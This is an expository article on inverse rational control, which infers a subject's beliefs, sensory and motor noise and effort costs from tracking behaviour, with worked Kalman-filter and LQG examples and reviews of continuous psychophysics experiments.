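# Inferring an animal's or a person's beliefs, noise and costs from sensorimotor behaviour: inverse rational control

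## What is being inferred: an agent that acts well on a mistaken model

Inverse rational control is a method in computational neuroscience that uses an animal's or a person's movements to infer what they believe about the world. The researcher records the subject's movements during a task, then searches a large family of simulated agents for the one that moves most like the subject. Each agent acts as well as it can given its own model of the task, but the models differ, and nearly all of them are wrong in some way. The best-matching agent gives estimates of the subject's beliefs about how things change, the noise in its senses and movements, and how strongly it prefers to avoid effort.

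A person is using a mouse cursor to follow a dot on a screen. The dot moves in a random walk, with the computer shifting it a small random distance left or right on every frame, independently of earlier shifts. The best forecast of its next position is therefore its present position. But the person mistakenly thinks the dot has momentum, so after it has gone right for a few frames, they expect it to continue and aim the cursor a little ahead of it. When the dot doesn't keep moving right, the cursor overshoots and the person has to bring it back.

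Straub, Rothkopf and Diedrichsen (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, simulated a tracker that believes the target has a randomly changing velocity as well as random jumps. As expected, the simulated cursor overshot the target. They also fitted the model to recordings of three people tracking a blurred blob that moved in a true random walk. The fit suggested that two of them believed in a velocity the blob did not have, while the estimate for the third was close to zero. Three people is a small sample, and the overshoot was a result of the simulation, not the recordings. Someone who measured only the gap between cursor and blob would call the two people inaccurate, but according to the fitted model they sensibly moved to where they expected the blob to be.

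### Hidden states, beliefs and policies

The *state* is everything in the task that matters and can change, here the positions of the dot and the cursor. Researchers call it hidden because the subject cannot observe it directly. An *observation* is the state plus some random error from the subject's senses. From all its observations and actions so far, the subject forms a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. For example, a tracker might believe that the dot is most probably two centimetres right of centre, with a fair chance that it is half a centimetre to either side of that point. The *policy* is the rule the subject uses to choose an action given its belief. The *cost* is what the subject tries to keep small, usually some mixture of distance from the target and effort of moving. Researchers who study foraging talk instead of rewards, which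 are costs with the sign reversed.

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) formulate this as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. A POMDP has a set of possible states *s*, actions *a* and observations *o*. It also has transition probabilities *T*, which give the chance of each next state after an action; observation probabilities *O*, which give the chance of each observation in a given state; a reward *R*; and a discount factor γ, a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A list of numbers, θ, fixes *T*, *O* and *R* as the subject understands them.

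At each moment the subject revises its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing probabilities in the light of evidence:

$$b_t(s_t)=\frac{1}{Z}\,O(o_t\mid s_t;\theta)\int T(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1};\theta)\,b_{t-1}(s_{t-1})\,ds_{t-1}$$

In the equation, read from right to left, the subject takes its previous belief, moves it forward one step according to how it thinks the world behaves, and then gives more weight to the states that would best explain the new observation. Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. The tracker who believes in momentum makes their mistake in *T*, inside the integral, though their eyesight may be good and their arithmetic correct.

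The policy comes from a further equation. Write *Q*(*b*, *a*; θ) for the total future reward that the subject expects if it holds belief *b*, takes action *a* now and acts well afterwards:

$$Q(b_t,a_t;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[R_t+\gamma\,\max_{a}Q(b_{t+1},a;\theta)\right]$$

The subject chooses the action with the highest *Q*. The subscript on the expectation shows that the subject also uses θ to predict what will happen next. A mistake in θ therefore affects both where the subject thinks the dot is and what it thinks will happen if it moves.

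*Q* depends on the belief, not the state. The subject has full access to its own belief but not to the state, so it can plan over beliefs much as a chess player plans over positions. Even so, no one can solve POMDPs exactly in general. Tracking has an exact solution when the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. For harder tasks, researchers train neural networks to approximate the policy.

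### What the subject knows and what the researcher knows

So far we have described the subject's problem, but a researcher studying the subject faces a different one, with different unknowns.

| | The subject | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Senses it through noise | Knows it, having programmed the task |
| Sensations | Has them | Usually cannot record them |
| Belief | Acts on it | Cannot record it |
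| Movements | Makes them, with some error | Records them |
| True parameters, φ | May have them wrong | Chose them |
| Subject's own parameters, θ | Acts on them, perhaps without being able to state them | Wants to estimate them |

The researcher has a record of where the dot was, but the subject has to infer its position from noisy sensations. Kwon and colleagues locate the sensory noise inside the subject's nervous system, so no camera or microphone in the laboratory could record what the subject sensed. To evaluate a candidate θ, the researcher therefore has to consider all the sensations the subject might have had and weight each by its probability.

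The problem is easier when the experimenter knows what the animal observes. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, used a foraging task in which food comes and goes in two closed boxes, and the colour of each box, visible to both animal and experimenter, gives an unreliable hint about whether it holds food. They explicitly assume that nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the colours and hardly any from the animal's eyes, so the experimenter has the animal's observations and only its beliefs are hidden. This assumption is reasonable for a coloured box but much less so for a faint blob in visual noise, where the whole difficulty is seeing the blob.

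### The true parameters and the subject's own

Later sections use Kwon and colleagues' notation for the two sets of parameters. The true parameters φ govern how the world behaves, in particular how the target moves and when the reward arrives. The subject's parameters θ govern the subject's observations, beliefs and choice of action. The subject predicts how the world will change using *T* with θ, while the world actually changes according to *T* with φ.

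The foraging task shows how much the difference can matter. Wu and colleagues simulated an agent whose θ they had deliberately made wrong. In one of the boxes, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step when the box is empty and disappears with probability 0.05 per step when the box is full, but the agent thinks these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10. When the agent opens the box and takes any food inside, it knows the box is now empty, so its belief that food is present drops to zero. If we ignore the colours, the true chance that food is present after one, two and three steps is 0.15, 0.27 and 0.37, while the agent's belief is 0.20, 0.34 and 0.44. The agent therefore has reason to return to the box sooner than a well-informed one would. But the true chance eventually levels off at 0.75 and the agent's belief at 0.67, and from the ninth step onwards the agent underestimates the chance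 of food. An observer who knew only φ would have difficulty seeing that the early overestimate and the later underestimate come from the same pair of wrong numbers.

The agent also believes the colours are slightly more informative than they are. In units where a piece of food is worth 1, pressing the button that opens a box costs 0.3, each step of travel costs 0.2, and resting in the middle earns 0.2.

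Unlike the beliefs in θ, these costs cannot be false. The agent's estimate of how often food appears can be false because φ contains the actual rate, but φ contains no correct value for how much the agent should dislike pressing buttons. The same is true of the noise in a subject's eyes or hands, although the subject might have a mistaken belief about how noisy its eyes are.

### Rational and optimal

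In this literature, a *rational* agent has the best policy for its own model, while an *optimal* agent has the best policy for the true model. Kwon and colleagues describe the animals they have in mind as "rational but not optimal". Xaq Pitkow, the neuroscientist whose group developed the method, defined rational as optimal for the wrong model in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. He was thinking partly of laboratory animals whose behaviour looks foolish in the experiment but would be perfectly good in the wild.

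If an action counts as rational whenever some model of the world would justify it, then perhaps no action is irrational. Pitkow more or less grants this. He allows that every apparent irrationality might turn out to be rational under the right assumptions, and that researchers who call a behaviour irrational may simply have missed the reason for it. Asked whether one can assume that agents behave rationally, he answered that one cannot, but that researchers often do.

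I think the worry is serious, and that the reply has to come from the family of models.

Almost any behaviour is rational under some model, so researchers make the claim that a subject is rational testable by writing down a limited set of models before looking at the data. Wu and colleagues limit the set by assuming that the agent knows the structure of the task but may have the numbers wrong. For example, it knows that food comes and goes at random, but perhaps not how often. They add that the set can be widened, for example to include an animal that superstitiously believes the two boxes fill up together. A wider set covers more real animals but also makes the claim of rationality easier to satisfy.

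The definition leaves out subjects who hold the right model but reason badly from it. A search limited to agents who reason well will misidentify such a subject as reasoning well from a wrong model, because that is the closest match among those agents.

### Beliefs as well as rewards

Inverse rational control is related to inverse reinforcement learning, an older and better-known method in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. According to Wu and colleagues, it usually takes the dynamics as known, so the researcher assumes that the agent understands how the world works and infers only what the agent wants.

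The person with the cursor keeps running past the dot. If the researcher assumes that this person knows the dot follows a random walk, the researcher will have to conclude that the person likes to be ahead of the dot, or at least does not mind it. But that supposed preference would vanish if the person were told that the dot has no momentum. Inverse rational control estimates beliefs and costs together, so the researcher can attribute the overshoot to a mistaken belief that the dot has momentum.

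Wu and colleagues cite two earlier efforts, by Herman and colleagues in 2016 and by Reddy, Dragan and Levine in 2018, that estimated rewards and dynamics together, but only for agents who can see the whole state. Wu and colleagues claim their method is new because it estimates both when part of the state is hidden, so the subject can be unsure of the current situation as well as wrong about the rules.

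"Inverse optimal control" has more than one meaning. Wu and colleagues use it for estimating the dynamics when the rewards are known, the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning. Straub and colleagues use it for estimating noise, costs and beliefs together, which is very close to what Wu and colleagues call inverse rational control. In the broad sense of the term, inverse rational control is inverse optimal control with the subject's possibly false beliefs among the unknowns.

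### Where the method came from

Inverse rational control comes partly from the study of movement. In 2002 Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed optimal feedback control as a theory of how the nervous system coordinates the body. Under this theory, according to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025), the nervous system may correct the errors that threaten the goal and leave the others alone. Someone reaching for a cup can take a slightly different path every time, so long as the hand ends up at the handle. A modeller using the theory works forwards from a cost and a description of the body and its noise to the movements that an optimal controller would make.

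Two features of the theory are reasons to work backwards from behaviour. First, the modeller has to choose the cost function, and Almani and colleagues still consider it a challenge to find a single one that explains a wide range of movements. Second, the controller estimates where the arm is by using the brain's own estimates of how the arm and its surroundings behave, and these may be wrong.

Wu and colleagues named inverse rational control in 2018. They place their work closest to Bayesian theory of mind, a line of research in cognitive science that models how one person infers another's beliefs and desires from their actions. They say earlier models of this kind dealt with hidden facts that stay fixed until someone discovers them, whereas the food in the boxes appears and disappears while the animal is elsewhere. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) then combined the method with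 an analysis of neural activity, and Kwon and colleagues extended it to steering tasks, where positions and movements vary continuously and the experimenter cannot observe the subject's sensations.

All three of these papers tested the method on simulated agents, whose parameters the researchers already knew. That is the right place to start, because a real monkey's parameters are unknown and the estimates can't be checked against them. But these tests show only that the method works when a rational agent produced the behaviour. The tracking data of Straub and colleagues are more direct evidence on whether animals and people are enough like such agents. In the 2021 interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Pitkow said his group was applying the method to worms, mice, monkeys and humans, but was not yet far enough along to compare them.

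The main difficulty is that different subjects can produce much the same movements. A cursor that lags behind the dot may belong to someone who sees the dot poorly and waits for more evidence, or to someone who sees it well and is in no hurry. An animal that keeps returning to a box may expect the food to come back quickly, or may hardly mind the trip. Wu and colleagues ran into this when they tested their method on 5,000 time steps of simulated foraging. The fitted agent expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the original agent did, and a higher estimated cost of pressing the button made up for it. When the fitted agent foraged, it chose its actions about as often as the original, divided its time among the locations in the same way, and left similar gaps between presses. They attribute the discrepancy to limited data and expect more data to shrink it. They may be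 right about these two agents, whose parameters were already close. But if two sets of beliefs and costs lead to exactly the same behaviour, more data from the same task cannot distinguish them.

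## Choosing a task: continuous tracking in place of separate trials

The researcher therefore has to choose a task that makes it possible to distinguish beliefs from costs. The task has to yield enough data to estimate several quantities at once, and the subject's movements have to depend on all of them. For more than a century, most perception experiments met neither requirement, because experimenters deliberately designed them to measure perception alone.

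### How separate trials measure perceptual noise

Psychophysics is the study of how perception depends on the physical stimulus. Its basic measurement is the *threshold*, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a subject can report with some fixed reliability, such as 75% correct. Gustav Fechner described the first methods for measuring thresholds in 1860, and Bonnen's doctoral dissertation on vision, *3D motion* (2018), explains how one of them became the standard. In this method, the experimenter picks a set of stimuli in advance, with differences ranging from invisible to obvious, and shows each of them many times.

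Bonnen, Burge and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous psychophysics*, used this method to measure how precisely people can see the position of a blurred blob of light on a noisy screen. On each trial the blob appeared twice, for a quarter of a second each time, with a gap of a tenth of a second. In one display it was at the centre, and in the other it was at one of nine positions, either the centre or one of four places on each side. The subject then said whether the second blob was to the left or the right of the first. This is called a two-interval forced-choice (2IFC) task, "forced" because the subject has to pick an answer even when guessing.

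The analysis uses signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar. It assumes that the subject senses the true position plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Because the subject compares two sensed positions, each with its own noise, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 σ. If the second blob is really a distance δ to the right, the chance that the subject answers "right" is

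$$P(\text{right})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When δ equals σ, this chance is 76%. The researcher therefore plots the proportion of "right" answers against the offset, fits the S-shaped curve, and measures how far the blob has to move to take the subject from 50% to 76%. That distance is the threshold, and under these assumptions it equals the perceptual noise σ. Someone who tends to say "right" when unsure moves the whole curve sideways but leaves its steepness alone, so the habit does not change the threshold.

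Each trial yields only a left or right answer, which may be a guess, so the researcher has to estimate a proportion at every offset, and that takes many trials. Where the true chance is 76%, thirty trials give an estimate with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Bonnen and colleagues ran thirty trials at each of nine offsets, three times over, for each of six blobs, which comes to 4,860 trials per subject. William James complained about the tedium of such experiments as early as 1890. According to Straub and colleagues, untrained subjects lose interest, and their lapses add variability unrelated to their eyesight. Laboratories have therefore usually tested a few highly trained people.

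### Following a blob with a mouse

Bonnen and colleagues reasoned that anyone who can say where a blob is can also point at it, and should point less accurately as the blob gets harder to see. So they had subjects use a mouse to keep a small red cursor on the centre of a blob that moved in a random walk for 20 seconds. This general approach, in which the subject keeps adjusting a response to a changing stimulus, is called *continuous psychophysics*. The idea of treating a person as one component of a control system goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in the 1940s. Aviation researchers later studied pilots this way, but they were not trying to measure how well pilots could see.

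In Bonnen's experiment, the blob was brightest at its centre and faded outwards, against background noise that was redrawn on every frame. It came in six widths, with standard deviations from 11 to 29 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree of visual angle). All six had the same total light, so the wider blobs were fainter. The screen ran at 60 frames per second, and on each frame the blob moved horizontally and vertically by random amounts with a standard deviation of one pixel, or about 1.3 arcminutes. The only subjects were three of the authors. Each tracked every blob width for twenty trials, giving 400 seconds and 24,000 recorded positions per width.

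The simplest summary of such a recording is the *cross-correlogram*. The researcher converts the positions of target and cursor into velocities, then asks how well the target's velocity at one moment predicts the cursor's velocity a time τ later:

$$\rho(\tau)=\frac{\operatorname{cov}\left(v^{\text{target}}_{t},\,v^{\text{cursor}}_{t+\tau}\right)}{s\left(v^{\text{target}}\right)\,s\left(v^{\text{cursor}}\right)}$$

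Here *s* is a standard deviation. Velocities work better than positions because a random walk's position resembles its recent positions whatever the subject does, while its velocity on each frame is independent of its velocity on every other frame. If the subject responds roughly linearly, the cross-correlogram therefore shows the response to a single small jolt of the target, which is zero at first, then rises to a peak and declines. In all three subjects, wider and fainter blobs gave a lower, later and broader peak. The height, lag and width of the peak were so closely related that any of them could have served as a score, at least in the one subject whose values Bonnen plots against each other.

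A score of this kind ranks the blobs but does not give σ. To get σ, Bonnen and colleagues modelled the subject as a Kalman filter, the best possible method of estimating the position of something that moves in a random walk and that one sees through Gaussian noise. At each frame the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the newly sensed position *y*:

$$\hat{x}_t=\hat{x}_{t-1}+K\,(y_t-\hat{x}_{t-1})$$

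The Kalman gain *K* settles within a few frames to a value that depends only on *r*, the standard deviation of the blob's steps divided by σ:

$$K=\frac{r\sqrt{r^2+4}-r^2}{2}$$

Given the size of the blob's steps in this experiment, a subject whose σ was 10 arcminutes would close about 12% of the gap on each frame, and one whose σ was 50 arcminutes would close less than 3%. Someone who sees the blob badly should follow it slowly, because most of its apparent movement is noise. Engineers normally use the filter to estimate a target's position. Bonnen and colleagues already knew the position, so they used the filter to estimate σ instead. They treated the cursor's position as the subject's estimate and searched for the σ that made the recorded cursor path most probable.

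The σ from tracking rose with blob width, as the forced-choice threshold did, and within each subject the two had a correlation of at least 0.98. Such high correlations are not very surprising, because each rests on six points and both measures climb steadily with width. The slopes on logarithmic axes are better evidence. They were 0.98, 1.02 and 1.12, so when one measure doubled, the other roughly doubled too.

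The two measures nevertheless differed by a factor of about ten: a blob with a forced-choice threshold of 1 arcminute gave a σ of about 10 arcminutes in tracking. Part of the reason is that forced-choice subjects can average over the 15 frames in which the blob stays still, while the σ from tracking describes a single frame. To test this, Bonnen and colleagues varied the length of the displays from one frame to fifteen. Thresholds improved up to somewhere between 50 and 100 milliseconds and then levelled off. The one-frame threshold was about twice the fifteen-frame threshold, which reduces the factor of ten to about five. Compared with an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of the images, people were about 20 times less precise in the forced-choice task and about 40 times less precise in tracking. Bonnen and colleagues attributed the remaining factor of two largely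 to motor noise.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because the Kalman filter contains no motor noise. The filter treats the cursor as a direct readout of the subject's belief, so any unsteadiness of the hand or reluctance to move it is attributed to σ. Straub and colleagues later fitted models that include both to the same recordings and got estimates closer to the forced-choice thresholds.

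Each subject spent 40 minutes tracking. Straub and colleagues assume that 800 forced-choice trials take about 20 minutes, and at that pace 4,860 trials would take about two hours. The difference in time is larger than this suggests, because Bonnen and colleagues collected far more tracking data than they needed. In simulations by Straub and colleagues, two minutes of tracking gave a 95% interval for σ that averaged 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. For 800 forced-choice trials, they cite an interval of 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value for the corresponding quantity, the width of the S-shaped curve. They conclude that tracking is at least ten times faster. However, their simulated subjects behaved exactly as the fitted model assumed, and real ones may not.

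### Fingers and eyes

A target can also move towards and away from the subject. In a 2017 experiment by Bonnen, Alexander Huk and Lawrence Cormack, three people pointed a finger at a target that moved in a three-dimensional random walk on a stereoscopic display. An infrared device recorded the fingertip, and the cursor moved the same distance as the finger. Each person did fifty 20-second trials, and one of the three did not know the experiment's purpose. All three tracked the target worse in depth than from side to side or up and down, and their cross-correlograms for depth were lower, later and broader.

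The researchers changed the task to separate several possible causes of the slower tracking in depth. At a distance of 85 centimetres, a movement in depth shifts the image in the eye by less than a tenth as much as the same movement sideways. Varying the size of the target's steps showed that this explained only part of the difference. The direction in which the finger had to move did not explain it. Sideways tracking slowed to roughly the speed of tracking in depth when the target was visible only through the small differences between the images in the two eyes. Most of the remaining delay therefore probably comes from the slow comparison of the two images, not from the arm. *A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral and depth motion* recorded gaze instead of finger movements and found the same difference in ten people, with a larger σ from a Kalman filter for motion in depth.

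Gaze also has the advantage that animals already use it to follow things. In *Lawful tracking of visual motion in humans, macaques, and marmosets*, Knöll, Pillow and Huk (2018) showed subjects a film of dots streaming outwards from a moving point, as a scene does when one moves forwards. One human, two macaques and one marmoset all followed the point with their eyes without training. When they saw the same film again, their eye movements were remarkably similar over long stretches. So few subjects provide little evidence about differences between the species, but the study shows that one task, and so one family of models, can be used for all three. This would be difficult with a task that depends on spoken instructions.

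### Delays of a few milliseconds

The cross-correlogram also measures delays, which forced-choice experiments seldom do. In *Continuous psychophysics shows millisecond-scale visual processing delays are faithfully preserved in movement*, Burge and Cormack (2024) used the Pulfrich effect to test how precisely it measures them. The visual system processes a dim image slightly later than a bright one. So if one eye gets less light than the other, a pendulum swinging straight across the view seems to move in an ellipse, nearer when it swings one way and farther when it swings back.

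Five people, three of whom did not know the purpose of the study, used a cursor to follow a bar that moved horizontally in a random walk. They viewed it with one eye at a time, at three levels of brightness. The cursor began to respond 150 to 200 milliseconds after the target moved, and most of that delay did not depend on brightness. To measure the part that did, Burge and Cormack shifted the cross-correlogram for the dim image along the one for the bright image until the two matched best. At the largest difference in brightness, the shift was between 4 and 10 milliseconds.

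The same people then did a forced-choice version with both eyes open. The bar swung back and forth, and they reported which way it was moving when it seemed to be in front of the screen. The researchers delayed one eye's image on the screen to find the delay that cancelled the illusion. Averaged over people and brightness levels, the two methods differed by 0.16 milliseconds. Individual comparisons varied more, with a standard deviation of about 2 milliseconds. The precision in the paper's title therefore applies to the average, but the agreement is still striking for two such different tasks.

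Tracking worked here because the researchers needed only the difference between two conditions. The arm adds a delay in both, which subtraction removes, provided that the arm behaves the same way whether the image is bright or dim. Subtraction can't isolate the perceptual noise itself or the cost of effort in this way. Burge and Cormack also had less success when people tracked the bar with both eyes as it moved sideways and in depth. Their equations predicted how sideways motion should disturb the response in depth, but the predictions matched the early part of the disturbance in only about half the cases, and the later part hardly at all.

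### Patients and children

Continuous tracking suits people who are unlikely to sit through thousands of trials, because sessions are short and the instructions are simple. Pisu, Koselevs and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous psychophysics in the clinic*, tested twelve adults aged 54 to 86 at an eye clinic where they were receiving injections for retinal disease. A session of ten trials took about four minutes, and eleven of the twelve completed two sessions. Scores were highly repeatable in the six people for whom the researchers could check this. They were not significantly related to visual acuity, the ability to read a letter chart, but the sample may have been too small to show a relationship. Repeatability doesn't show that the test measures eyesight, because a stiff hand could affect scores in much the same way in every session. The researchers call for ways to separate vision from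 movement.

Recording gaze lets people do a tracking task without using their hands. Perimetry, which maps the visual field to find areas of poor sight, normally requires the patient to stare at one point and press a button whenever a light appears elsewhere. *Eye-Movement–Based Assessment of the Perceptual Consequences of Glaucomatous and Neuro-Ophthalmological Visual Field* asked people only to follow a moving blob with their eyes. In one condition the blob also jumped to a random place every two seconds, which is useful because a jump can land in a part of the field that the person sees badly. *Eye Movement Evaluation in Multiple Sclerosis and Parkinson's Disease* used nearly the same two conditions, with four minutes of recording per person.

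In *Continuous psychophysics* (2023), a set of symposium abstracts from the Vision Sciences Society, Clara Mestre and Colin Downey report that by three months of age babies' eyes respond to a screen moving in depth almost as adults' eyes do, and that a test can take less than two minutes. In another abstract, David Burr and colleagues had people track a quantity other than position, by marking on a number line how many dots they saw as the number changed.

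### What each design choice buys

The step size of the random walk matters most, because together with σ it fixes the Kalman gain. In the original experiment the steps were small compared with the noise, and in that range *K* is nearly equal to *r*, so doubling σ almost halves the gain and visibly slows the cursor. If the steps were five times as large as σ, the best policy would be to jump almost all the way to each new sensation, and doubling σ would lower the gain only from 0.96 to 0.88, which would be difficult to detect in a cursor path. Large steps can also carry the target off the screen. Even with the original small steps, the blob wandered over 20 seconds with a standard deviation of about 35 pixels in each direction, in a field 300 pixels wide. With very small steps, the subject barely has to move and hand tremor swamps the response. Using several step sizes, as Bonnen, Huk and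 Cormack did in one of their experiments, helps because a single σ must then explain tracking at all of them.

Longer trials waste less of the recording. Bonnen and colleagues discarded the first second of each trial, while the subject was catching up with the blob, which is 5% of a 20-second trial. But subjects get tired, and researchers need separate trials to calculate their margins of error, because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as independent data. Bonnen and colleagues therefore resampled whole trials. Other groups have used trials of 11 seconds (*Perceptual consequences of interocular differences in the duration of temporal integration*) or 30 seconds (*Study protocol TransTAM*, a plan for research on emotional disorders).

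Recording 60 positions a second captures the shape of the response, which a slower rate would blur. Bonnen and colleagues call each frame a mini-trial, but the 24,000 positions recorded in 400 seconds are not 24,000 independent measurements. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independent noise on every frame is a simplification. This assumption can make a researcher too confident in a fit.

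Testing several contrast levels helps separate perceptual noise from motor noise and effort costs. Making the blob fainter should change σ but leave the subject's motor noise and dislike of effort roughly the same, so any difference between levels is probably perceptual. The faintest level needs care, because people may give up on a target they can still just see, which would mean that their willingness to make an effort has changed too.

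A visible cursor removes most of the uncertainty about where one's own hand is. Without it, subjects would have to estimate their hand's position while tracking the target, and errors in that estimate would look like errors about the target. Bonnen and colleagues used a small, bright red cursor, and chose a blob as the target rather than a striped patch because a blob has an obvious centre to point at. Researchers studying memory and internal prediction may instead remove information, as in the steering task described in a later section, where the target vanishes. Tracking with the eyes involves no cursor, but each eye movement changes where the target's image falls on the retina, and perceptual noise may change with it.

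### What separate trials still do better

For a researcher who only wants to estimate σ, forced choice is the cleaner method. A shaky press of the "left" key still counts as "left", so motor noise rarely affects the data, and neither does the cost of effort. The experimenter controls exactly what the subject sees and for how long. Because the trials are separate, the probability of the whole session is, to a good approximation, the product of the probabilities of the answers. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, point out that researchers can treat perception, decision and movement as successive steps in a single trial. In a continuous task, each action changes what the subject believes next, so the researcher needs a POMDP. Forced choice can also test how things look, such as whether a bar seems to be in front of the screen, when there may be nothing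 for the subject to point at.

However, forced-choice thresholds are not a perfect standard. Straub and colleagues cite comparisons in which different trial-based tasks gave different thresholds for the same stimuli, partly because some tasks place demands on memory and others on attention. Subjects also let one trial influence their answer on the next, even when the trials are independent. Tracking and forced choice would therefore still give somewhat different thresholds even if the model of tracking were exactly right.

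How a subject tracks a target depends on how they expect it to move and how much effort they will spend to stay on it, as well as on perceptual and motor noise. This mixture makes tracking a poor way to isolate σ but a good basis for inverse rational control, since pressing one of two keys reveals almost nothing about the subject's expectations or effort. The two kinds of task also work well together, as they did in 2015. Twenty minutes of forced choice with the same blobs gives an estimate of σ that does not depend on assumptions about effort or motor noise, and the researcher can compare it with the σ from the tracking model.

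## Writing down the agent: four models of a person tracking a target

To infer noise, effort and beliefs from a cursor path, a researcher needs a complete model of the person moving the cursor. Straub and colleagues use a *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) model, a form of POMDP with an exact solution. It is linear because each new state is a weighted sum of the last state and action, plus noise. It is quadratic because costs grow with the square of effort and of distance from the target, so doubling the error quadruples its cost. All the noise is Gaussian.

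### The three equations

The state *x* at frame *t* is a short list of numbers, here the positions of the target and the cursor. The action *u* is the velocity the person gives the cursor, and *y* is what they sense. The LQG model consists of a rule for how the state changes, a rule for what the person senses, and a total cost:

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_{t-1} + V\epsilon_t$$

$$y_t = C x_t + W\eta_t$$

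$$J=\sum_{t}\left(x_t^{\top} Q\, x_t + u_t^{\top} R\, u_t\right)$$

The capital letters are matrices, which are tables of weights, and ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row. The symbols ε and η are Gaussian random numbers drawn anew on every frame. The person chooses actions that minimize *J* on average.

| Symbol | General meaning | In the tracking task |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | How the state carries over by itself | Target and cursor both stay where they are |
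| *B* | How the action changes the state | The hand moves the cursor and not the target |
| *V* | Size of the random changes | The target's step size σ_rw and the action variability σ_m |
| *C* | What the senses register | Both positions |
| *W* | Size of the sensory errors | σ for the target, σ_p for the cursor |
| *Q* | Cost of the state | Squared distance between target and cursor |
| *R* | Cost of the action | *c* times the squared velocity |

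*Q* and *R* are costs here, whereas in the POMDP equations *Q* is the future reward and *R* is the reward. The matrix *C* is unrelated to the control cost *c*.

### Estimating where the target is

The best estimate of the state comes from the Kalman filter of the previous section, extended to allow for the person's own last action:

$$\hat{x}_t = \tilde{x}_t + K\,(y_t - C\tilde{x}_t),\qquad \tilde{x}_t = A\hat{x}_{t-1}+Bu_{t-1}$$

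The Kalman gain depends on *P*, the variance of the error in the prediction:

$$K = PC^{\top}\left(CPC^{\top}+WW^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

$$P_{t+1} = A\left(P_t-K_tCP_t\right)A^{\top}+VV^{\top}$$

The second line is a *Riccati equation*, which computes each frame's *P* from the previous frame's. *P* and *K* settle early in a trial of about a thousand frames, so Straub and colleagues use the settled values throughout.

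In one dimension these matrices shrink to single numbers. Suppose the target's random steps have a variance of 1 and the person's perceptual noise has a variance of 6. The gain is then *K* = *P*/(*P* + 6). The correction reduces the error variance from *P* to (1 − *K*)*P*, and the target's next step adds 1. When *P* has settled, the reduction and the addition balance:

$$P=(1-K)P+1 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{P^2}{P+6}=1 \;\Rightarrow\; P^2=P+6 \;\Rightarrow\; P=3$$

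So *K* = 3/9 = 1/3, and the error variance after each correction is (1 − 1/3) × 3 = 2. A single glimpse has an error variance of 6, so the person removes two thirds of the error variance by remembering earlier glimpses. Bonnen's formula for the settled error variance also gives 2.

Now suppose the person believes that the steps have a variance of 3. Their own calculation gives *P*² = 3(*P* + 6), so *P* = 6 and *K* = 6/12 = 1/2. They expect an error variance of (1 − 1/2) × 6 = 3. The target, however, still takes steps with a variance of 1. Each new error consists of half the old error, half the target's real step and half the sensory error, so the real error variance *E* satisfies

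$$E=\tfrac14(E+1)+\tfrac14\cdot 6 \;\Rightarrow\; \tfrac34E=\tfrac74 \;\Rightarrow\; E\approx 2.33$$

This person's false belief makes them less accurate than they could be, though they are still more accurate than they think. It raises the gain by half but the typical error (the square root of the variance) by only 8%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would hardly notice the false belief, but the faster corrections would show in the cursor path.

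### Deciding how far to move

The best action comes from a *linear quadratic regulator*, which multiplies the estimated state by a control gain *L*:

$$u_t=-L\hat{x}_t,\qquad L=\left(B^{\top}SB+R\right)^{-1}B^{\top}SA$$

*S* measures the cost the person will incur from the present state onwards if they act optimally. It has its own Riccati equation, which runs backwards from the end of the trial.

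In the one-dimensional example, let *d* be the distance from cursor to target and let *u* be how far the person moves in one step. The distance cost is 1 and the control cost *c* is 2. A move of *u* costs 2*u*² and leaves a distance of *d* − *u*, which will cost *S*(*d* − *u*)² in the future. The sum is smallest when *S*(*d* − *u*) = 2*u*, so

$$u=\frac{S}{S+2}\,d \qquad\text{and}\qquad L=\frac{S}{S+2}$$

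If the person moves by this amount, the move and the remaining distance together cost 2*S*/(*S* + 2) per unit of squared distance. *S* also has to include the cost of 1 for the present distance:

$$S=1+\frac{2S}{S+2} \;\Rightarrow\; S^2=S+2 \;\Rightarrow\; S=2$$

So *L* = 2/4 = 1/2, and the person closes half the estimated distance on each step.

Holding back lowers the average total cost. Suppose the person with *K* = 1/3 sees the cursor perfectly and moves it exactly as they intend. If they closed the whole estimated distance each time, the mean squared distance would be 3 and the mean squared movement 1, for a total cost of 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Closing half of it raises the mean squared distance slightly, to 3.33, but cuts the mean squared movement by two thirds, to 0.33, for a total cost of 4.

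We can calculate *L* without the noise variances and *K* without the costs because of the *separation principle*. In an LQG problem, one can work out the best estimator and the best controller independently and then combine them. Future noise raises the expected cost by the same amount whatever the person does now, so it doesn't affect which move is best. Moving doesn't make the person's estimate of the target less accurate either, because they know what movement they commanded and can allow for it. Straub and colleagues point out that perception still affects action, since the controller acts on the estimate. Someone with poor sight closes the same fraction of the estimated distance as someone with good sight, but their estimate moves more slowly, and so does their cursor.

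### Fixing the scale of the cost

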